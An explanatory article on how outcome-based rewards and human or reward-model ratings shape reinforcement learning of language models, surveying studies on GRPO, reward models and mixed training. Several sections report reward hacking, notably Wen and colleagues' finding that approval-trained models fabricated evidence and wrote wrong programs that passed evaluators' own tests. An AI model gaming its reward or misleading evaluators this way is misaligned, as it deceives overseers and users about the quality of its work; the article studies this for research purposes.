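# How outcome scores and human ratings together shape what a reinforcement-learning agent learns

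## What are outcome scores and human ratings, and how can one agent be trained on both?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For an agent that plays a video game, the score can be the game's points. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the score may come from a program that checks a measurable result, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, or from people's opinions of the answer. Researchers call training on checked results "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and training on people's opinions "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Many developers now use both on one model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, cite several recent general-purpose models with public weights that learned from both, and attribute this to the complementary strengths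 of the two signals.

### One program, scored two ways

Suppose a user submits a function whose loop runs one step too far and asks a language model to fix it. The trainer can run the repaired function against a set of tests and award 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. This number is an outcome score, and the program that computes it is a verifier. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model partly this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. For mathematics, a rule checked the final answer, which the model had to write in a fixed format so that the rule could find it.

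A person can also read the repair and rate it. Wang and colleagues quote a reviewer who found that the answer fixed the bug, gave the full corrected code and did what the user had asked, but who wanted comments in the code, especially on the line where "<=" had become "<". Tests would not detect the missing comments, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

Human readers also miss faults. Someone who skims a tidy function can easily overlook that it crashes on an empty list, whereas a test that supplies an empty list exposes the crash every time, provided someone has written that test.

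Verifiers tend to be too strict. Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects "180 minutes" because its reference answer is "3 hours". Scorers trained on human opinion tend instead to be too generous, giving answers high marks for being long or for agreeing with what the user believes.

When a program can check the agent's work, it is usually better to start with that check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and that the trainer can read it to work out what it rewards. The guide also acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness has no such check. For example, there is no unit test for whether an explanation will make sense to a beginner.

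### How a score changes the model

The model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or answer, partly by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and draws one, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Drawing an answer this way is called sampling, and the reward is the number the sampled answer receives.

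In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert writes the update as a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the model's internal numbers that would make a given answer more likely, and the number measures how good that answer was. If the number is positive, the update makes the answer more likely; if it is negative, less likely. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and repeat the cycle over thousands of batches of prompts.

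So in this standard set-up the policy never receives the reviewer's remark about comments. Whatever the reviewer meant has to pass through one number.

The raw reward makes a poor multiplier, because a pass on a problem the model always solves carries less information than a pass on one it nearly always fails. Trainers therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now common way to compute it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods trained an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average:

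$$\text{advantage} = \text{score} - \text{group average}$$

Suppose the model attempts the loop repair eight times and two attempts pass. The group average is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update therefore makes the two passing programs more likely. Every piece of text in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a passing program has no comments, the update reinforces the lack of comments along with the correct loop.

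GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to questions the model finds very easy or very hard, and proposes a variant without it, Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when scores are only 0 or 1, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with division and to its square without. Evenly split groups therefore produce the largest updates under either rule, but the difference is smaller with division. For the same contrast between right and wrong answers, a group of eight with one pass produces an update about 66% as large as a group of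 eight with four passes under GRPO, and about 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. Human ratings could still distinguish between eight programs that all pass, which is one practical reason to want a second scorer.

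### From comparisons to a reward model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1 which used only rule-based rewards, trained on 512 answers a step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers. Human raters could not keep up with that volume, so trainers collect a much smaller set of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts the judgements and can then score new answers in bulk.

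The judgements are usually comparisons. People use a five-point scale differently, so one rater's 3 may be another's 4, and choosing between two options is easier. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of an agent and said which they preferred. They could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, and pairs they couldn't compare were left out of the data. With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead.

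The step from choices to scores goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person picks one over the other. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

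$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and the fraction is the probability the model assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the commented program at 2.0 and the bare one at 1.0, it predicts that a rater will choose the commented program 73% of the time. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the bare program, which the model gave only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, this time in the bare program's favor.

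The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of −14.5, an example from Wang and colleagues, therefore means something only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This doesn't matter within a group, because subtracting the group average removes any constant, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that group averages suit models trained on comparisons. But it makes it awkward to add such a score to an outcome score of 0 or 1.

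A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores for other answers can be wrong. Policy training then searches for high-scoring answers and will find some that the reward model overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert's RLHF Book describes the learned reward as "at best a proxy objective".

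More comparisons would not fix all of these problems, because some come from what the network is trained to predict. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways people's preferences differ from a single score: they drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. Two raters may prefer the commented program for different reasons, one because it teaches and the other because it looks professional, but their choices are recorded identically.

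The raters may not be people. DeepSeek-AI introduces its helpfulness reward model as a way to capture human preferences, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 training pairs. The company queried DeepSeek-V3 four times per pair, shuffled the order of the two answers to cancel any position bias, and kept only pairs with a clear margin. This labelling is cheap and probably consistent, but it trains the reward model to approximate DeepSeek-V3's judgements, which are themselves an approximation of what people like.

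### Four ways to mix the two

A trainer with a verifier and a reward model still has to decide how they meet.

The simplest way to train on both is to choose the scorer by task. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system for a model that works with both images and text. Checkers score tasks that have a known right answer, while a learned preference model and some fixed rules score open-ended ones. No single answer receives both kinds of score, but both kinds shape the same network. Tests alone would score the loop repair, so the readability of the code would not affect its reward.

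Mixing by sum puts both scores on the same answer:

$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome score} + \lambda \times \text{human rating}$$

The rater weight λ sets how much a human rating counts relative to a pass. If λ is large enough, a program that fails but is rated highly can outscore one that works but is rated poorly. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested combining the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results on GSM8K than the verifiable reward alone, and noisier averages across other benchmarks. *Tulu 3* therefore recommends leaving the scores out. That seems right for arithmetic, but GSM8K measures only whether the final number is correct, so it is poorly suited to showing the benefits of ratings.

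With a gate, the rating counts only within limits set by the outcome. For the loop repair, the trainer would score readability among the programs that pass and give zero to the rest. STEP3-VL-10B's training uses a gate on open-ended answers. If a check detects an invented reference or link, the reward drops to zero regardless of the preference model's score. A gate prevents the worst trade-offs that a sum allows, but if all of a learner's answers fall outside the limits, they all get zero and it learns nothing from the ratings.

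The last option is to mix by stage, training on one signal and then the other, in either order. The Tulu 3 developers tuned their models on preferences first and then trained them on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI put preferences last. The final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek-AI added reward-model scores only in the last 400. The company says it kept that period short because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

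Real training recipes combine these arrangements. In those last 400 steps, DeepSeek-AI also mixed by task, using rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score general prompts. It added a small score to every answer for keeping to one language, because an earlier version had switched between English and Chinese while reasoning.

### Neither signal is pure

That language score is hard to classify because a program computes it, like an outcome score, but it reflects a human preference. It measures the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek-AI added it because people find text with a higher share easier to read, and kept it although its own tests showed a slight loss in performance.

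Human ratings and outcome scores are better seen as the ends of a range, with a user's thumbs-up somewhere in the middle. Software can count thumbs-ups as exactly as it counts passed tests, but each one records a user's judgement, and the count doesn't show what the user was judging. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about votes on websites. The top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange it tends to be the most correct.

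A learned reward model can also be closer to an outcome score than to a human rating. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* is a neural network, but its training labels came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct. It can still score answers wrongly, as any neural network can, but its labels don't reflect human preferences.

An outcome score is only as reliable as the checks that produce it. A program can pass a suite of three tests by returning the three expected values without solving the problem, much as a confident tone can lead a hurried reader to accept a wrong answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes correctness rewards, including those from unit-test suites, as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them. That is mostly true of an exact match against a known answer, but too generous for such a small test suite. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy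 Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats wrong passes and wrong failures as systematic even in mathematics, whether the checker is rule-based or a small language model, and corrects for them when computing the advantage.

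## What does an agent learn from each signal on its own?

A direct way to see what each signal teaches is to take two copies of one model, reward one for human approval and the other for correctness, and compare them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks and had people judge the results. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They found that training for approval made models more convincing but not more correct. Later work on their code showed that half of the experiment was less fair to human feedback than it looked.

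### Three stand-ins for human opinion

One task was reading comprehension, using questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task was writing Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

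Both models were small, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each. Llama 2, from Meta, answered the questions after learning to imitate earlier answers and arguments. DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs after learning from the benchmark's reference solutions.

Training used no live raters. For the questions, the team built two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on 8,525 arguments about QuALITY questions that people had judged without a time limit, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

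Human verdicts on programs were too scarce to train a reward model, so the team imitated raters with a rule. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically tried a program on two or three simple tests of their own. The team therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the full test suite did (0.49). Although the rule imitates a hurried rater reasonably well, it is still a verifier that runs two tests instead of 34.

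In the final step, people judged the model's answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which version had written each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five readers from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

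### More convincing, but no more correct

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely moved.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
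| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the wrong answers looked. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

For programs, the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4 points and their approval rate by 14.3. If correctness stayed level, such similar increases mean that nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. Among evaluators who read the task-specific policy's arguments, the error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6. On the same assumption, this implies that they also rejected about five more correct answers for every hundred answers they judged.

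The outputs suggest how this happened. Both versions of the model invented evidence when answering questions, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. In one answer, the trained version made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the reader accepted them as proof. It also argued consistently for one side, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

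After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator caught the mistake in the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

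Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rates. Error rates rose for 90% of the evaluators on programs and for more than 70% on questions, so a few gullible people can't account for the averages either.

### The same models trained on correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the true outcome as the reward. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to 160 questions chosen at random from the 250. This time, correctness rose. Approval rose slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than it had when the reward imitated human raters.

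On questions, the explanations stayed unconvincing, and readers often reported being unsure. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so a poor argument for the right answer received the same reward as a good one, just as a loop repair passes its tests with or without comments. Results were better for programs. Evaluators became more confident about them and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This makes sense because people inspect the same code that the tests run.

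Only the reward changes in this comparison, but for programs, both rewards come from tests and differ in how many tests they use. The program results therefore show what a policy learns when its scorer checks as little as a hurried person would. They can't show the effect of people's taste, because no one's taste was part of the reward, so the contrast between the two signals is less clean than it first appears.

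### What could the scorer see?

A worse problem with the questions is that the study's table of training data doesn't list the passage as input for either the policy or the task-specific reward model. It lists the question and answer options for the policy, and adds the chosen answer and the argument for the reward model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code to find out what each model was given.

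The policy received only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy usually couldn't work out the answer. Neither reward model received any of the story, so neither could recognise a right answer, and the policy could learn little except how to sound right.

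When they reran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the study. Each trained model had settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't process texts of that length, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training with the learned reward model raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

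In their critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute the reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing text, but their own control run doesn't fit that explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. So the missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the fall in accuracy depended on the older model or the older prompts, and the control run doesn't show which. The new prompts also gave the reward model a mechanical check on invented evidence by indicating which quotations matched the story word for word. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would catch the corrected policy's mistakes more easily.

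Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say the gaps were part of the design, because a rater who is short of time can't check a long article either, and that they didn't ask for deception in their prompts or rewards. This reply has some merit, but a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, as the study's own evaluators could, and they had presented their method as standard.

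The evaluators did accept more wrong answers even though they had the passage, but the QuALITY results are a poor guide to how much ordinary training on ratings misleads people. The flaw also spoils the appendix's comparison for questions. People who had read the passage without a time limit labeled the correct options, so the outcome reward carried information about the story that the reward models never had.

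The programming results hold up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy towards dense, unreadable programs, but the critics write in the forum version that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, which has already caused problems in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

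### A weak judge that sees everything

A fairer test would give the scorer everything it needs except skill. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge takes the place of human raters.

The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the question and the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. For comparison, another copy of the policy trained with an answer checker.

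The judge could solve about 67% of these problems, and the policy started slightly below that. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the policy's accuracy to 72.6% on problems it hadn't trained on. After that, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts were correct less often. The copy trained with the answer checker peaked at 77.3%.

Training with the weak judge at first improved the agent's mathematics, to a level above the judge's own, presumably because it is easier to spot a bad solution than to write a good one. Later, the judge's mistakes made the agent worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means training so hard against an imperfect scorer that the score rises while true quality falls. Stopping early is hard to time, because a trainer who has only the judge's verdicts sees the reward rise throughout and can't tell when accuracy peaked. Kenton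 and colleagues got better results by adding an AI critic that argued against each solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady.

The judge's one advantage over the answer checker was that the policy's reward dropped less between training problems and new ones, which suggests that the policy memorised fewer answers. But a judge that passes wrong answers can pass them on both old and new problems, so a small gap in reward doesn't guarantee a small gap in accuracy.

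This is better evidence than QuALITY of what an agent learns from imperfect judgments, with one reservation. The judge standing in for human raters was frozen throughout, so a trick that worked once kept working. People might notice the same confident flourish after a hundred solutions, but a reward model trained on their old ratings would keep rewarding it unless someone collected new ratings and updated the model.

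### Right answers from faulty steps

Outcome scores don't measure the reasoning between the question and the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured what these scores miss on GSM8K word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters in several ways and had people check its reasoning as well as its answers.

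In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model was given five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right number, and then repeated the cycle. In the human-guided version, the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer was used as its answer.

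Outcome training and imitation produced about equally accurate answers, with error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%. Outcome training needed much less human work, because a final number takes one to four tokens to write, while a written solution takes hundreds.

But when annotators checked the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model, against 11.4% of those from the imitator. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of his three daily outings. The model correctly computed that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day", an error that a program checking only the final number would miss.

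Both models improved when a reward model chose among the 96 solutions. The outcome-trained model still had faulty steps in 12.4% of its correct solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model that also trained on human labels for individual steps. Annotators produced those labels by comparing each solution with a reference solution and marking the first serious mistake. Their judgements were far better informed than a reader's verdict after three minutes, but much narrower, since nobody asked them whether the solution was pleasant to read.

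The 12.4% that Uesato and colleagues describe as the best result of training directly on final answers is the best only among models that had never learned from human-written solutions. In the same study, a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% with the same kind of selection. Outcome training seems to have largely preserved sound habits that a model already had, but it was much worse at producing them from scratch.

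The annotators also disagreed a lot. For the 12.4% figure, both annotators found a fault in 2.1% of solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. For the 3.8% figure, those shares were 0.5% and 7.1%. The model with the 12.4% figure does worse on both counts, but with 200 solutions per model, counting only the faults both annotators found leaves about four faulty solutions against one.

### How a reward model trained on answers learned to check steps

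Uesato and colleagues also got sounder steps without any human judgement of the reasoning. They sampled solutions, labelled every step of a solution "correct" if its final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong, and trained another reward model to predict the label after each step. When they used this model in reinforcement learning instead of only checking the final answer, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contained a faulty step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

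The reward model only estimates what the answer check measures exactly, but its errors were useful. On average, its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, and with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues suspect this happens because a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's. Averaging over many examples probably helps too. Most solutions with a wrong step end in a wrong number. A few end in the right number by luck, but nothing in the text marks them as lucky, so the network learns to give wrong steps a low score even in those cases.

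Training with only an answer check used every solution that reached the right number, including those with muddled reasoning. Training with the reward model instead used the highest-scoring of 96 solutions to each problem, which was more likely to be correct at every step. The reward model also helped when it was only used to choose among the imitator's solutions. Among chosen solutions with the right final answer, the share with faulty steps fell from 11.4% to 4.4%.

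A score that reflects the steps also helps a system decide when not to answer. When each model skipped the 30% of problems where the reward model's confidence was lowest, the imitation-trained model's error rate fell to about a fifth of its original level, while the outcome-trained model's fell to about a third.

A reward model trained on outcomes can learn to recognize bad steps only if those steps lead to bad outcomes. Uesato and colleagues warn that this is more true of mathematics than of most other domains. If the outcome were a user's satisfaction, manipulating the user could improve it, and the reward model would then learn to give manipulation a high score.

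### When there are only two answers to choose from

More recent measurements suggest that right answers from wrong reasoning have become rare in mathematics but remain common elsewhere. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) compared MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a task in which a model read two replies to a prompt, wrote a critique and chose the better one. The verifier checked the model's choice against a human's. Developers use such models as reward models.

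Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model on MATH-500, but they were much more common when models compared replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26.1% of the cases where it chose the right reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6%, and a specialised model with seven billion parameters in 44.2%. In one example, a model chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic had rejected the worse account for its historical errors.

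The reason that Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give is the number of possible answers. A model that reasons badly about a mathematics problem can go wrong in countless ways and will seldom land on the right result. A model that reasons badly about two replies still picks the right one half the time. Suppose a share $s$ of attempts rests on sound reasoning and always succeeds, and that unsound attempts succeed with probability $g$. Then, among the right answers:

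$$\text{share with unsound reasoning} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

An outcome score gives the same reward for a right answer whether the agent reached it by skill or by luck. Suppose half of the agent's attempts are sound and always reach the right answer. If there are two options and an unsound attempt has a one-in-two chance of being right, a third of the right answers are lucky, and the reward for those doesn't help the agent learn to judge well. If the chance is one in a thousand, only about 0.1% of the right answers are lucky.

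We can roughly check this calculation against the measurements. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply about 82% of the time on this benchmark. If it guessed whenever its reasoning was unsound, about 22% of its right choices should have had unsound reasoning, and the measured figure was 26%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessing predicts about 24%, and the measured figure was 34%. So guessing could account for much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

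Some of the rest may come from how the critiques were judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each critique, including its own, by its similarity to one written by a human. Two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons, and this method would mark one of them as flawed. The Alibaba team tested the method against hand-made labels and found its main form about 92% accurate, but on only 49 examples.

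The number of possible answers can't fully explain how often correct answers come with faulty reasoning either. GSM8K answers are whole numbers with no list of options, yet Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps in 12.4% of one model's correct solutions. The face-mask solution had correct arithmetic but nonsensical sentences, so it wasn't a lucky guess. Between 2022 and 2026, the models became much stronger, and the checking changed from people marking individual steps to an AI model comparing whole solutions with a reference. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

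Training on the choice alone also makes the critiques less varied. Wang and colleagues counted 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in the critiques of a model rewarded only for choosing correctly, and 4,436 when the reward also counted agreement with human critiques. The outcome-only model relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". These words fit almost any winning reply, so the model could keep using them without losing reward.

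The QuALITY experiment had the same weakness. Wen and colleagues cut the answer options from four to two, which doubled the chance that a blind guess would earn the outcome reward, and the reward did not depend on the argument. One would expect unconvincing explanations from such a reward. Developers of mathematics training sets often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Neither remedy is available for a model whose task is to choose between two replies.

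## What happens when one model is trained on both?

Most developers want one model that can solve an equation and draft a tactful letter. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta and New York University (2025), tests whether one model can learn from both signals without losing either skill. The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model that already follows instructions.

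### Five training runs from one model

The team trained the model on mathematics alone, on chat alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on both at once. A verifier scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the chat replies. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each answer received only one kind of score, depending on its task.

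The policy learned through online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers that the current policy has just written. For a mathematics problem, the trainer paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For a chat prompt, it paired the replies with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. The loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, but the score of an answer is now a measure of how much more likely the policy makes it than a reference model does:

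$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss levels off. The trainer uses each scorer only to pick a better and a worse answer, so it doesn't matter that the verifier's scores are 0 or 1 and the reward model's scores have no fixed scale.

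Two of the tests were sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and AMC23. The other two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compare a model's replies to user prompts with those of a reference model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the replies, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
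| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by about a quarter. Joint training kept 9.9 of the 11.3 points that mathematics training had added, and it did slightly better on both chat tests than chat training alone.

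The mathematics-only model leads on both mathematics tests, which contradicts Lanchantin and colleagues' claim in the table's caption that the combined models beat every single-task model on all four tests. The mathematics-only model's lead over the joint model is within the margin of error, so "comparable", the word they use in the text, is fairer.

The model's skill at mathematics depended largely on which stage came last. When chat came last, the MATH500 score fell from 58.7 to 33.3, well below the model's starting score. Later training did much less harm to chat skill. When mathematics came last, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9, although the second stage contained no chat prompts.

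Some of the other differences may come from the amount of training. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps. The joint run had 50,000 chat prompts and the chat stage after mathematics had 100,000, each with up to 15,000 steps. The score of 78.8 may therefore be due more to the extra chat training than to the earlier mathematics training.

The two orders also differed in β, which was 0.01 when chat came last and 0.1 when mathematics came last, so the policy could move further from its starting point during the chat stage. (The mathematics stage also kept replacing its reference model with newer copies of the policy, which weakens the effect of β.) But the joint run also used 0.01 and kept its mathematical ability, so a small β can't be enough to cause the loss. The more likely cause is that the chat stage had no mathematics problems to correct the drift.

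These results come from one small model, with a reward model standing in for people during training and another AI model doing so afterwards. The scores depend heavily on the judge. The chat-only policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, but 83.1 when the judge was GPT-4-1106, an older OpenAI model. A higher chat score also needn't mean more accurate replies, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after approval training.

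### Why would a verifier improve chat?

Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the chat tests include prompts about mathematics and code, which have right and wrong answers. A policy trained with a verifier would answer more of those correctly and so win more comparisons. This fits both the rise from 62.8 to 71.9 and the smaller gains of the mathematics-only model, which scored seven points higher than the starting model on Arena-Hard.

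But the model with the best AlpacaEval score had the worst mathematics scores in the table. Its large amount of chat training may explain that, and the guess could still be right about part of the gain. Scoring the mathematics and code prompts in the chat benchmarks separately from the rest would test the guess. If it is right, most of the improvement should be on those prompts.

### Chat training doesn't always damage mathematics

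Yin, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, reached a very different result in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They noted that comparisons of the two signals usually change both the prompts and the scorer, so they varied each separately. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with four billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Every run made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm. In the mixed runs, chat prompts replaced half the mathematics prompts.

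| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half and half | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half and half | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
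| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat alone raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. On the harder AIME problems, training with the verifier did slightly better. Chat quality depended far more on the training, staying low with a verifier but improving with a reward model as the prompts became more open-ended.

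One possible explanation for the mathematics gains is that Qwen3-4B-Base could already solve many of these problems and needed only a little training to do so reliably. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4. In an analysis of the mistakes, most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors and very little from better formatting.

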